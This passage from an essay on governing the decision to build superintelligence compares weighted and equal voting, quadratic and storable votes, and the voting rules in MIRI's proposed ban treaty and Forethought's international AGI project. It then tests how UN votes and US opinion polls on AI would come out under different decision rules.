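| One vote each | 1 | 1 | 40% | Fails |
| Expected years gained or lost | 9.5 | 4.5 | 58% | Passes |
| Years that could be lost | 10 | 50 | 12% | Fails |
| Years between the best and worst outcomes | 30 | 70 | 22% | Fails |
| Expected gain or loss, if each extra year is worth slightly less than the one before | 2.6 | 3.0 | 36% | Fails |

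The last row values y years of life at y^0.74. The exponent reflects a typical level of risk aversion, which Bostrom takes from health economics research. Even this mild adjustment reverses the result.

Someone who wants to maximize total expected years should choose the second row. Someone who thinks killing is worse than failing to save would probably prefer the third, which gives no weight to possible benefits. Voters would therefore have to settle much of their moral disagreement about superintelligence before they could agree on how to count the votes.

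They would also have to agree on the risk. In this example, the two groups want different things only if the risk is between 29% and 67%. Below that range both gain, and above it both lose. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) reports that median forecasts of extinction are often around 5%. At that level of risk, everyone in the example would vote yes.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey consider the objection that anyone who could measure stakes this precisely would already know the best decision. They reply that stakes show how much a choice affects someone, but not which option she prefers. This reply works for a new road, where the neighbours clearly have a lot at stake whether or not they want it. It fails for expected years of life, because the same estimate of risk determines both the size of a person's stake and which way she should vote. Weighting votes by the years a person could lose requires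 only her age and a table of life expectancy, which avoids this problem but leaves out everything people might gain.

Poverty and work make stakes even harder to measure. A poor woman with 50 years left would have an expected gain from building worth 41 years of her present life if success also made her life twice as good. If none of the benefits reached her, she would lose 17.5 years on average. A worker of the same age whose life became 20% worse after AI took his job would lose the equivalent of 13.6 years on average, despite the chance of living 20 years longer. All these weights depend on how governments share out the benefits, which nobody can know at the time of the vote.

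Investors' profits are a stake too, and AI-developing countries could ask for extra votes because of them. Angell and Huseby accept that rich people would sometimes have more influence under proportional voting. But they argue that a large sum of money isn't necessarily a large interest, and that a few poor people about to lose a place central to their way of life could outweigh a billionaire.

### How long would different people want to wait?

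Bostrom's work on timing applies the same reasoning to the choice of a date. In one version of his model, the wait that gives a person the longest expected life is

t = (1/r) × ln(p × (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)),

where p is the risk of disaster if building happens today and r is the rate at which safety research reduces it. The person's yearly risk of death is m₀ before superintelligence and m₁ after it. If the formula gives a negative number, the best wait is zero.

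If the risk shrinks by 10% a year, Bostrom finds that the best wait for an average person with 40 years left is about eight months when the risk starts at 20%, and 9.4 years when it starts at 50%. For the two groups in the example, suppose the risk starts at 35% and success brings the 1,400-year life expectancy that Bostrom assumes. By the formula, people with 50 years left should then want to wait 7.8 years, and people with 10 years left shouldn't want to wait at all. During a 7.8-year wait, about 54% of the second group would die, compared with 14% of the first.

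Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst off usually favours an earlier date, because delay harms old, sick and poor people most. He considers an opposing view that about 70 years is a full life and further years add little. The young would then have the stronger claim, since they haven't had their 70 years. Bostrom rejects this view because the extra years would be healthy, unlike most people's old age today.

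Better medicine could bring the two groups closer together. Bostrom thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years for superintelligence if people became confident that treatments would cut age-related decline by 90% within five years, because most people could then expect to live that long. Narrow AI might help find such treatments during a tool-only period.

In the online discussion of Bostrom's paper, Jan Kulveit objected that the analysis leaves out much of what people care about, such as their children's survival. Bostrom replied that concern for children favours delay, but concern for ageing parents favours speed. Another critic said that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom answered that he was working out what one moral view implies, and that it isn't his whole view.

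Kulveit's objection matters for weighted votes even if Bostrom is right that these concerns roughly cancel out across the population. In the example, weights based on expected years let the motion pass with 58%. If just 15% of the people with 10 years left voted no for their grandchildren's sake, the motion would fail. They would be blocking it with large weights they received because building was supposed to be good for them.

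Haggstrom doubts that ordinary people would accept anything like the risks in Bostrom's models. He expects that most would find it absurd to accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in return for living to 1,000. His earlier paper, *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson would accept 2%. In the life-years example, even people with 50 years left should accept up to 29%. Haggstrom's guess is a reason to ask people before assigning their stakes, though it isn't evidence of what they think.

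Bostrom cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over that supports asking people how much they have at stake. More than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The people who made decisions for them systematically underestimated this reluctance. An official who assumed that the very old had little to lose could make the same mistake.

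Given these problems, giving each person one vote seems the better rule for permission. It treats each person's death as an equal loss and doesn't require anyone to estimate the risk before the vote, though it doesn't measure stakes exactly.

Future people would have an enormous stake if they counted. *The standard case for delaying AI appears to rest on non-utilitarian assumptions* sets out the argument that protecting all later generations outweighs any harm delay does to people alive today. But Tännsjö argues in *Future People, the All Affected Principle* that the all-affected principle doesn't require giving a say to people several generations away. Brighouse and Fleurbaey would have the whole electorate represent future generations, so everyone's voting weight would stay the same. AI systems might also have a claim to votes if they had interests, but people would first have to decide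 whether they did and who should vote for them.

### Can voters show how much they care?

If officials can't measure stakes, voters could try to show them. Simply asking wouldn't work, because anyone could claim the highest possible stake. Quadratic voting makes exaggeration expensive. Each voter pays the square of the number of votes they buy, so one vote costs 1 and ten cost 100. Since the nth vote costs 2n − 1, someone willing to pay twice as much for one more vote will buy about twice as many in total.

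If voters pay with money, the rich can show more concern than the poor. Someone with $1 million to spend could buy 1,000 votes, while someone with $1 could buy one, even if both cared equally about staying alive. A company could also get far more votes by dividing its money among many people. With $10 billion, it could buy 100,000 votes as a single buyer, but if it gave $10,000 each to a million people, they could buy 100 million votes between them.

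The method also relies on each vote having a real chance of changing the result. In a worldwide referendum, that chance might be one in a billion. Even someone who valued her stake at $10 million should then pay only about one cent for an extra vote. Most buyers might be people who enjoy making a point or who overestimate their influence.

Governments could give everyone an equal budget of credits instead. This would remove the advantage of wealth, but with only one question on the ballot, the credits would have no other use. Someone with a mild opinion would spend all of them, and so would someone who was dying, so the result would be the same as a headcount.

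Storable votes have the same weakness. Each voter gets one vote for every decision on a list and can save votes for the decisions that matter most to them. With five decisions, a person could cast all five votes on superintelligence and none on the rest. But if the other four concerned matters like fishing quotas, almost everyone would do this. People who feared extinction would have an extra reason to save nothing, since they might not live to use the votes later.

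A related proposal by Goodin and Tanasoca gives everyone the same total voting power to divide among all the decisions that affect them. Angell and Huseby object that this makes a person's weight on one decision depend on her votes on others. A patient who had used most of her voting power to save her local hospital would have little left for the vote on superintelligence, though she would have just as much at stake.

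Quadratic and storable votes also show how strongly people feel, but Brighouse and Fleurbaey don't think strong feelings alone justify extra voting power. A healthy person terrified by a film about robots might cast as many votes as a patient with a year to live.

Both methods would work better for setting the conditions for permission, where voters have several things to trade against each other. They could divide their credits among cheaper medicines, support for displaced workers, stricter inspections and wider profit sharing. A patient could spend most of her credits on medicines, and a worker could spend his on support. Each would still have one equal vote on whether to permit building superintelligence at all.

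## Should the countries that develop AI have special standing?

Even if everyone on Earth had an equal vote, a few governments could decide whether the result took effect, because most of the computers that train advanced AI are on their territory. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, compiled partly from customs records, estimates that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China. The American lead is growing, with 78% of new AI computing power going to the United States in the first half of 2026, according to the news report *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, but many are weaker models.

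China's share of the world's computing power depends on what one counts. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of leading AI computing power at the end of 2025, while five American companies owned 71%, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. *China's share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030* (Li, 2026) quotes the Chinese engineer Wu Hequan, who gives China 21% and the United States 46%, but his figures are for computing capacity in general. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty, since Epoch AI thinks smuggled chips may make up about a third of China's AI computing power.

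No other country comes close. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy point out in *The Compute Coalition* (2026) that all of Europe's publicly reported large AI data centres together seem to have less computing power than a single American site in Indiana. But Taiwan and the Netherlands have leverage through the chip supply chain. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, and it depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes.

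If votes were proportional to computing power, the United States could reach a two-thirds majority alone. China, with 10% of the votes, could not block a decision even under the IMF's 85% majority rule. China would have no reason to accept such a system, so proposals for special standing usually rely on reserved seats, vetoes or negotiated shares.

### Why give them special standing?

A verdict that the United States or China rejected would probably not hold. In 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute estimated in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that if only the United States stopped, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped and nobody else did, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up. A ban therefore needs both countries at the start and nearly everyone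 else soon afterwards.

As with vetoes, this argument supports giving these countries a special say over prohibiting superintelligence more than over permitting it. But China might see an American project as a threat to its survival, and it might try to sabotage the data centres if it had no say in approving the project.

The countries that develop AI also have the expertise. MIRI thinks only thousands or tens of thousands of people can do the research its proposed agreement would restrict, and many of them work in American or Chinese laboratories. An international body would need these people to design tests and recognise cheating. It could hire them without giving their governments extra votes, because being able to estimate a risk doesn't give anyone the right to impose it on others.

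### Should they have less say instead?

The United States and China would have a conflict of interest in a verdict on superintelligence. Their companies would earn much of the profit and their armies might gain a decisive advantage, while people everywhere would share the risk of extinction. A judge who owned shares in a company would have to withdraw from a case about it. Similarly, the UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Security Council votes on a peaceful settlement. The rule doesn't cover votes on sanctions or force, and council members have often ignored it.

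In the earlier ten-country example, a motion to permit building won six of nine votes, exactly two thirds. Without the two AI-developing countries, it would win four of seven, or 57%, and fail.

A milder version would discount only their votes in favour of building. Suppose a government that expects to profit votes yes on 90% of safe systems and 80% of unsafe ones. A yes from that government multiplies the odds of safety by only 1.125, because it would probably vote yes even if the system were unsafe, while a no halves the odds. It would take about six such yes votes to cancel one no. On these figures, an AI-developing country's objection deserves much more weight than its approval.

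Because the United States and China are rivals, an American inspector has a strong incentive to find fault with a Chinese system. American approval of the system would therefore be good evidence that it is safe, unless the two governments share the profits.

Excluding interested parties altogether would also be hard to do fairly. Taiwan and the Netherlands profit from AI chips, and a country with no AI industry might vote for a ban to hold back its competitors. More importantly, the United States and China would be unlikely to obey a prohibition that they had not been allowed to vote on. Recusal makes more sense for narrower decisions, such as whether a particular country has broken the rules.

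### MIRI's agreement: two governments maintain a ban

MIRI's draft treaty of November 2025 would maintain a ban on superintelligence. It would prohibit using more than 10^24 arithmetic operations to train an AI system, slightly less than developers used for some leading models in 2025. Training that uses between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need permission.

The treaty would have two main bodies:

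- An Executive Council sets policy, adopts the budget and appoints the head of the technical body. Its only members at first are the United States and China. MIRI's *Summary* says it may never have any others.
- A Coalition Technical Body tracks chips, monitors training and proposes changes to the technical limits.

The council acts by consensus, so nothing changes unless both members agree. Either member can also veto the technical body's decisions. In an emergency, the head of that body can change the limits immediately, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it.

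Only the council can amend the treaty. Other countries may recommend amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but the council doesn't have to adopt their suggestions. The United States and China could therefore lift the ban together even if all 191 other UN members objected. If either refused, the ban would stay, even if the rest of the world wanted to end it. MIRI suggests conditions for lifting the ban, such as years of success in solving problems of AI control, but the treaty text does not bind the council to them.

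The two countries would also have power over fairly small projects elsewhere. Sixteen leading chips of 2025, which together cost about $500,000, could perform 10^22 operations in around a week. A French university that wanted to train a model on those chips for longer than that would need written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector.

The council also decides whether a country has broken the treaty. Since it decides by consensus, the United States or China could block a finding against itself. MIRI relies on each of them to watch the other with its own intelligence services, and the treaty lets any member with credible evidence of a banned project respond with cyberattacks or, as a last resort, military strikes. The council reviews these actions afterwards. These measures might deter cheating, but a small country that discovered an American violation could do little about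 it.

Any member may withdraw on 12 months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. But it must first hand over or disable its large clusters of AI chips and its equipment for making advanced chips, and it can still face military action if it tries to build superintelligence. The United States has most of the world's AI computing power, and nobody could easily force it to give that up, so in practice these terms would bind weaker members much more tightly than the two on the council.

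MIRI would concentrate power in a few decision-makers so that the agreement can adapt quickly as AI changes. It also expects the council to grow if other countries have enough leverage to demand seats. Holding a large vote each time a technical limit needed changing would be too slow, but the decision to end the ban needn't be quick.

### Forethought's proposal: shareholders govern a project to build

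Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes almost the opposite, a joint project to build AGI and eventually superintelligence. The project would follow the model of Intelsat, an international organisation that ran communications satellites. Members would agree not to train leading models outside the project, and the draft treaty limits unapproved training to 10^27 operations, a thousand times the limit in MIRI's ban.

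The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They have about 9% of the world's people. Votes follow ownership, which Forethought divides like this:

| Owners | Share |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The other eight founders together | 15% |
| Countries that agree not to train leading models themselves | 10% |
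| Other countries and companies that buy shares | 23% |

Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model or choosing the values it should follow, need two thirds of the votes and the support of two thirds of the founders (six of the nine). If every share carried a vote, the nine founders together would have 67% of the votes, barely enough for a major decision.

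But many shares would carry no votes. Companies that buy shares wouldn't get votes, and Forethought proposes selling the 23% in stages. It also lists influence over decisions as a benefit for members only, so the 10% reserved for cooperating countries probably wouldn't carry votes either. The United States would then start with 52 of the 67 voting shares, or 78%. It would fall below two thirds only after other countries had bought more than 11 of the 23 shares on sale.

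The main limit on American power is the requirement that six founders agree. Forethought's summary includes it, but the draft treaty in the appendix sets the threshold at only two thirds of the votes. Under the treaty text, the United States could at first make even the major decisions alone.

Members would have to approve a general safety policy by two thirds of the votes, but starting a training run isn't on the list of major decisions. The United States might therefore be able to order the training of a superintelligent system by itself, and the allies would vote only on its release. That vote would come too late for anyone who fears losing control of the system during training.

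Forethought's proposal would give the allies some physical control. Half of the data centres would be outside the United States, and all the founders' leaders would have access to kill switches. If technically possible, the finished model would also be encrypted, and unlocking it would require two thirds of the founders. These safeguards could protect the allies better than their 15% of the shares, as long as the United States couldn't disable the safeguards.

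China could join by buying shares, but even if it bought all 23%, it would have about 26% of the votes, less than the third needed to block a major decision. It would not be a founder, because Forethought assumes the United States would refuse to include it. Forethought also admits that the arrangement is unjust to most of the world's population.

| Decision | MIRI's ban | Forethought's project |
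|---|---|---|
| If members can't agree | The ban stays | The project continues under its existing policy |
| Train superintelligence | The United States and China together | Probably the United States alone, within the safety policy |
| Release a finished system | The United States and China together | Two thirds of votes and six of nine founders |
| Stop the work | The United States or China, by refusing to lift the ban | The United States by voting, or perhaps any founder with a kill switch |
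| Change the rules | The United States and China together | Two thirds of votes and six of nine founders |

MIRI's rule is much safer than the other for someone who thinks superintelligence is too dangerous to build, because one refusal keeps the ban in place. But both rules are flawed for everyone outside the leading group, because neither lets most of humanity stop the leaders from going ahead.

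### What leading states received elsewhere

| Body or treaty | What leading states received | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| UN Security Council | A veto for each of five permanent members | Frequent deadlock, and the same five seats since 1945 |
| International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | 13 of 35 seats on its board, with no veto | The board can outvote powerful members |
| Intelsat | At least 50.5% of votes for the United States | A cap of 40% on the US share from 1973 |
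| International Seabed Authority | Seats in small groups that can block decisions | The United States stayed out |
| Nuclear test ban treaty | Each of 44 countries must ratify | The treaty has never come into force |
| Antarctic Treaty | A say in decisions for countries doing substantial research there | The group grew from 12 countries to 29 |

MIRI's council of two with vetoes is much more like the UN Security Council than the IAEA board, which MIRI says it emulates. Forethought recounts that powerful countries insisted on vetoes in the Security Council and small ones insisted on a high voting threshold. A decision needs nine of the 15 votes, so seven of the ten elected members can also block it. MIRI's council gives other countries no such protection. The UN's permanent members can also keep their privileges for as long as they like, because all five must ratify any amendment to the Charter.

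Countries with advanced nuclear technology have reserved seats on the IAEA board, but they can be outvoted. In June 2025 the board voted 19 to 3 to find Iran in breach of its obligations, with Russia and China voting against. The leading states could tolerate this partly because the board cannot enforce its findings. It can only pass them to other bodies, including the Security Council, where five of those states have vetoes. A superintelligence agency could divide the work the same way, with a similar board judging the evidence and another body deciding how to respond.

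A leading country may give up some of its power, as the United States did in Intelsat. It could have built a satellite system alone in 1964, but wanted the good publicity of an international one. At first, if members couldn't agree unanimously, major decisions needed the American votes plus another 12.5%, which meant winning over some Europeans. If the Europeans held out for 60 days, the additional share needed for decisions on matters such as budgets and launches fell to 8.5%, which the United States could get without them. The permanent agreement of 1973 capped the American voting share at 40%, however much the country used the system.

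But the United States needed the other members, since an international telephone call requires a network at the other end. A country with superintelligence might not need other countries. Forethought proposes replacing its temporary arrangement within five years of AGI, or in 2045 if that comes sooner. By then the other members might have nothing left to bargain with.

The Seabed Authority, which licenses mining in international waters, tried to accommodate countries with different interests. Its council includes groups of four large consumers of minerals, four large investors and four exporters, as well as a much larger group of developing countries. Substantive decisions need two thirds of the council, and a majority of any group can block them. The rules reserve a seat for the United States, but it refused to join. Forethought says this was because it wanted weighted votes, though American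 senators also objected to giving an international body authority over mining. In April 2025, President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for mining the international seabed under American law. An AI-developing country outside an agreement on superintelligence could also proceed under its own law, with far worse results.

The test ban treaty, by contrast, made the leading countries indispensable. It can come into force only when 44 named countries with nuclear reactors have all ratified it. India objected to this clause and blocked the treaty at the disarmament conference in 1996, so supporters took it to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3. More than 170 countries have ratified it, but Russia's withdrawal of its ratification in 2023 left the treaty without nine of the 44 it needs, including the United States and China. The treaty has still had some effect.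 From mid-1998 to the end of 2025, only North Korea is known to have exploded a nuclear device. That is an impressive record for a treaty without legal force, but a single exception could be fatal with superintelligence.

The Antarctic Treaty, which twelve countries signed in 1959, lets other countries earn a vote by doing substantial research on the continent. India gained this right, called consultative status, in 1983, and China did in 1985. This is fairer than a fixed list of voters, but a similar rule would be dangerous for AI. If only countries with advanced AI had a vote, other governments that wanted one would have a reason to start building advanced AI.

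Antarctica also has a ban on mining, with its own rule for ending it. The consultative members agreed to the ban in 1991, and until 2048 they can change it only unanimously. After that, a change will need ratification by three quarters of the consultative members, including all 26 from 1991, and mining will stay illegal until a binding system for regulating it is in force. This rule would suit superintelligence better than MIRI's amendment rule, because no small group could end the ban for its own benefit and regulation would have to be in place before the ban ended.

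### Separate majorities in the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phases out chemicals harmful to the ozone layer, has used voting rules that fall between equal votes and privileges for the leading countries. At first, if members couldn't reach consensus on deeper cuts, two thirds of them could decide, provided they accounted for at least half of the members' consumption of the chemicals. This gave the biggest users extra weight. In 1990 the members replaced the consumption test, and deeper cuts now need two thirds of all votes, including majorities of both the developing and the developed countries. The cuts bind even the members that voted against them.

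The members have always agreed on these cuts without a vote. In 1990 they set up a fund to help developing countries pay for substitutes, and China and India joined soon afterwards. The money probably mattered more than the voting rule, but because of the rule, each side knew the other couldn't impose cuts on it.

Copying this for superintelligence would be hard because the groups would be so unequal in size. Suppose the United States and China form one group and the other 191 UN members form the other. A majority of the first group would require both countries, so each would have a veto. The second group would gain nothing from its separate majority, because any motion with two thirds of all 193 votes would already have at least 127 of that group's 191.

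Adding the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, which supply essential technology, to the United States and China would make a leading group of five. Three votes would then be enough to pass a motion, so neither the United States nor China could block one alone. The three suppliers could pass a prohibition that both countries opposed, though it would be hard to enforce.

Another version would give the United States and China half of the total votes and all other countries the other half, as the World Bank's investment-guarantee agency does for developed and developing countries. With a threshold of two thirds, the United States and China would need a third of the other countries' votes to permit building. If all the other countries wanted a prohibition, they would need the support of only one of the two. Neither of the two could block a decision alone, but a third of the other countries' votes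 is very little support for a decision that could kill everyone. It would be better if permission also required a majority of the other countries, representing a majority of that group's population.

### Could two powers keep everyone else out permanently?

People outside the United States and China have reason to fear that special standing would never end. The nuclear non-proliferation treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states only those that exploded a device before 1967. The same five countries still have that status, although they promised to negotiate disarmament. A similar privilege over superintelligence would be much worse, because those who controlled it might monopolise most future inventions, from medicines to sources of energy, rather than one kind of weapon.

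MIRI's treaty would allow its council to amend the terms so that the United States and China could build superintelligence together while the ban stayed in force for everyone else. A country that objected could leave the treaty, but only after giving up its AI chips. Distrust between the United States and China makes such a deal unlikely at present, but the rest of the world shouldn't have to rely on that distrust lasting.

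Under Forethought's proposal, countries that don't join the project would receive some of the profits, access to certain models and a promise that nobody would use AI to violate their sovereignty. They would depend on the project's members to honor these terms, and the members would decide which countries were cooperative enough to qualify. A country that fell out of good standing would also lose its AI-related trade.

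In response to worries about authoritarianism, MIRI argues that power would be even more concentrated without an agreement, since a company could build superintelligence under the control of perhaps one to ten people. That is a good reason to prefer MIRI's treaty to a race, but it does not justify letting two governments end the ban by themselves. Requiring other countries' consent before the ban ends would not make the ban harder to maintain, and it would give those countries a better reason to join.

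The United States and China could still ignore the other countries' refusal. The physical safeguards MIRI mentions against members that leave could also help here. Chips could be designed to stop working without regular approval from several countries, or members could put important data centres in third countries that could seize them if someone broke the agreement. The United States might well refuse to move its existing data centres. Controls on new chips would be easier to accept, and they would become more effective as the old chips wore out.

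## How would the same opinions come out under different rules?

UN members recorded two votes on AI in 2026. One appointed a scientific panel, and the other approved a Russian draft on AI governance. Neither text would have permitted or prohibited building superintelligence, so the votes are weak evidence of what governments would decide about it. They are better evidence of how governments divide on AI and of how much a result can depend on the decision rule.

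### The February vote: 117 to 2

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created the panel without a vote by adopting its *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). Six months later, when the Assembly had to appoint the panel's 40 members, the United States asked for a recorded vote. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*, 117 countries voted in favour, the United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The American delegate called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence".

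The other 72 members didn't vote. The 117 votes in favour were 98% of the yes and no votes but only 61% of the membership. If the appointment had needed two thirds of all 193 members, it would have fallen 12 votes short, although only two countries voted against it.

Ukraine abstained because of one Russian nominee, who it said had close links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank. Under unanimity, that one complaint would have stopped all 40 appointments. An objection to one detail could also block a motion on superintelligence. EconoTimes reports that in November a UN committee approved a text on sand and dust storms by 179 votes to 3, and that the United States objected because the text referred to meetings held in Tehran.

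### The November vote: 79 to 57

That committee, the Assembly's Second Committee, also voted on the Russian draft. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it, according to Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026), and the whole Assembly is due to consider it in December. EconoTimes reports that the draft would confirm the UN as a host for talks between governments on civilian AI and development.

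The draft won 79 votes to 57. Kommersant reports 42 abstentions, as does *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state media outlet. EconoTimes reports 47, citing the UN's press release. The difference doesn't matter if only yes and no votes count. If abstentions count too, the draft has 44% or 43% of the vote and fails either way.

Russia could have reached two thirds of the yes and no votes by persuading 12 opponents to change sides, 18 opponents to abstain, or 35 abstaining countries to vote yes.

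Many opponents did not object to UN work on AI in general. Cyprus, speaking for the European Union, had welcomed the scientific panel in February. In November, Ireland, also speaking for the EU, objected that the Russian draft was an attempt to influence a separate UN process before talks on it had begun. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, said its objections were mainly procedural. Zambia abstained because poorer countries had no secure funding to take part in the next round of talks. A motion on superintelligence could also lose votes because of who proposed it or which forum it named.

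The votes were also probably far from independent. If all 27 EU members voted as Ireland's speech suggests, EconoTimes names 36 of the 57 opponents. Those 36 votes may reflect only eight separate judgements if we count the EU as one voter and Canada, Australia and New Zealand together as another.

| Rule | Scientific panel, February | Russian draft, November |
|---|---|---|
| More than half of yes and no votes | Passes with 98% | Passes with 58% |
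| Two thirds of yes and no votes | Passes with 98% | Fails with 58% |
| More than half of all 193 members | Passes with 61% | Fails with 41% |
| Two thirds of all 193 members | Fails, 12 votes short | Fails, 50 votes short |
| Unanimity | Fails | Fails |
| Simple majority with a US veto | Fails | Fails |
| More than half of yes and no votes, weighted by population | Passes | Unknown |
| More than half of yes and no votes, weighted by AI computing power | Fails | Fails |

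### Recounting the votes by population and by computing power

The UN's account of the February vote lists the opponents, the United States and Paraguay, but not the 117 supporters. Even so, the supporters must have had a simple majority by population, because the opponents have about 356 million people and the 117 least populous UN members have about 500 million. If those 117 were the supporters, the yes side would have had about 58% of the weight. If either China or India was among the supporters, the yes side would have had well over two thirds.

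If votes were weighted by population, the November result would depend on countries whose votes the news reports don't give, chiefly China and India, which together have almost 2.9 billion people. The 36 named opponents have roughly 1.1 billion. The four co-sponsors, together with Russia and Mexico, which also voted in favour, have about 340 million. Mills (2026), in *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules*, describes China as a champion of UN-centred rules, but that doesn't establish how it voted on this text.

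In a vote weighted by population, two governments could matter more than dozens of others. If China and India both voted yes, the supporters represented at least 3.2 billion people, and the 21 unnamed opponents would need a combined population of about 500 million to keep the draft below two thirds. If both countries abstained, the result would depend on the other 73 supporters and the 21 unnamed opponents.

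If votes were weighted by computing power, the United States alone would have defeated both texts, including the most popular one in February. It opposed both, and about 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 is in the United States. Even if every other country had voted yes, supporters would have had only about 28% of the weight.

### What do Americans want?

The polling on superintelligence itself comes from the United States. In late September 2026, the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 1,000 registered voters. It defined superintelligent AI as smarter than humans at nearly everything, including scientific research, strategy and persuasion. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58% opposed companies building it, and 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it.

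Earlier that month, Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reported support for a bill that would also ban superintelligence. In June, the AI Policy Institute, which polls opinion on AI, asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between pairs of policies. Its *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that they preferred mandatory safety and security standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, and to an outright ban on more powerful systems by 66% to 21%.

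The table shows whether a prohibition would pass under two thresholds in each poll, newest first. It treats each answer as a vote, although respondents were only giving their opinions.

| Poll | What people supported | Share | More than half of everyone asked | Two thirds of everyone asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mousicos, late September 2026 | Opposition to companies building superintelligence | 58% | Passes | Fails |
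| Common Dreams, September 2026 | A bill to pause AI and ban superintelligence | 68% | Passes | Passes narrowly |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | An outright ban, with mandatory standards as the alternative | 21% | Fails | Fails |
| Hardin, 2025 | No superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable | 64% | Passes | Fails |

Support for some kind of ban thus ranges from 21% to 68%. American opinion may have shifted a little between polls, but it is unlikely to have swung by 47 points and back. The difference more likely comes from the alternatives offered. Someone who wants strict standards may oppose companies building superintelligence when the only other answer is to approve, but choose standards over a ban when both are options. The June question also covered more powerful AI in general, so it might have put off people who would ban only superintelligence.

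This gives whoever writes the ballot a lot of power. A government that wanted building superintelligence to stay legal could offer strict standards alongside a ban and expect many people to choose them, while one that wanted a ban could leave the standards option off the ballot.

Voters could instead choose between standards and a ban first, and then between the winner and no regulation. On the June figures, standards would beat each alternative, whatever the order of the rounds. That makes them a fairer summary of American opinion than either extreme. But the vote would not settle what a developer has to prove, and standards that nobody could meet would amount to a ban. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) concludes that most voters want measures for the safe deployment of AI and reject both an outright ban and a free-for-all.

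Questions about worry give larger numbers than questions about policy. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival, which would be enough to pass a two-thirds vote. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that eight in ten people in another poll wanted AI kept under human control. Yet CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans want AI development slowed, not stopped. Counting worried people as votes for a prohibition would therefore overstate support for it.

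### Never, or not yet?

The 64% in the 2025 poll includes people who want different things. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that 30% of Americans think superhuman AI should never be developed. If the 64% includes all of them, another 34% of Americans would accept superintelligence once scientists agreed it was safe.

Before any such agreement, a motion to permit could win at most 36%. Afterwards it could win as much as 70%, enough for a two-thirds majority, without anyone changing their mind about what matters. The true figure would probably be lower, because some people in the 36% might be undecided or might oppose building for other reasons, and some of the 34% might not believe the scientists. Even so, votes held before and after a scientific panel reports could produce opposite results under the same rule.

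The Future of Life Institute, which ran the 2025 poll, campaigns for the prohibition it asked about. In *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, the institute encouraged independent researchers to run more similar surveys. Bryson Gillette's more recent figure of 58% suggests that the institute did not invent the opposition, although the two questions differ too much to confirm the institute's exact number.

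### What happens to people who aren't sure?

A referendum's result could depend on how it counts undecided people. The Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports a February survey in which 63% said AI was advancing too quickly, 19% said the pace was about right, 2% said it was too slow, and 16% weren't sure. Under a two-thirds rule, a motion that AI is advancing too quickly would fail if the total included the people who weren't sure. Excluding them would raise its support to 75%, and it would pass easily.

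Whether unsure people are counted can also decide a simple majority. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* reports that 41% of Americans thought federal regulation of AI would not go far enough, 27% thought it would go too far, and about a third were unsure. The first group is 60% of those who took a side but a minority of everyone, much like the Russian draft's supporters in the UN.

A motion to prohibit could reach two thirds of the votes cast with very few abstentions. With 64% support among all voters, it gets there if 4% of all voters stay at home and none of them are supporters. With 58% support, 13% would have to stay at home. Far more people than that don't vote in an ordinary election, so a motion with 58% support could pass, but it could also fail badly if its supporters were the ones who stayed at home.

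Campaigners can misuse undecided answers as well. Hardin quotes Max Tegmark saying that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That figure is everyone except the 5% who supported the current unregulated development, including people with no opinion and people who want AI developed under regulation. The 64% would be a much better guide to the result of a vote on a prohibition.

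Sampling error matters at these margins too. In a sample of 1,000, a result of 58% is safely above half, but 68% would be too close to two thirds to call.

### Would the rest of the world agree?

Americans are 4.2% of the world's people. If they all changed sides, the result of a worldwide referendum would move by only about four percentage points, so the American polls are weak evidence of the outcome.

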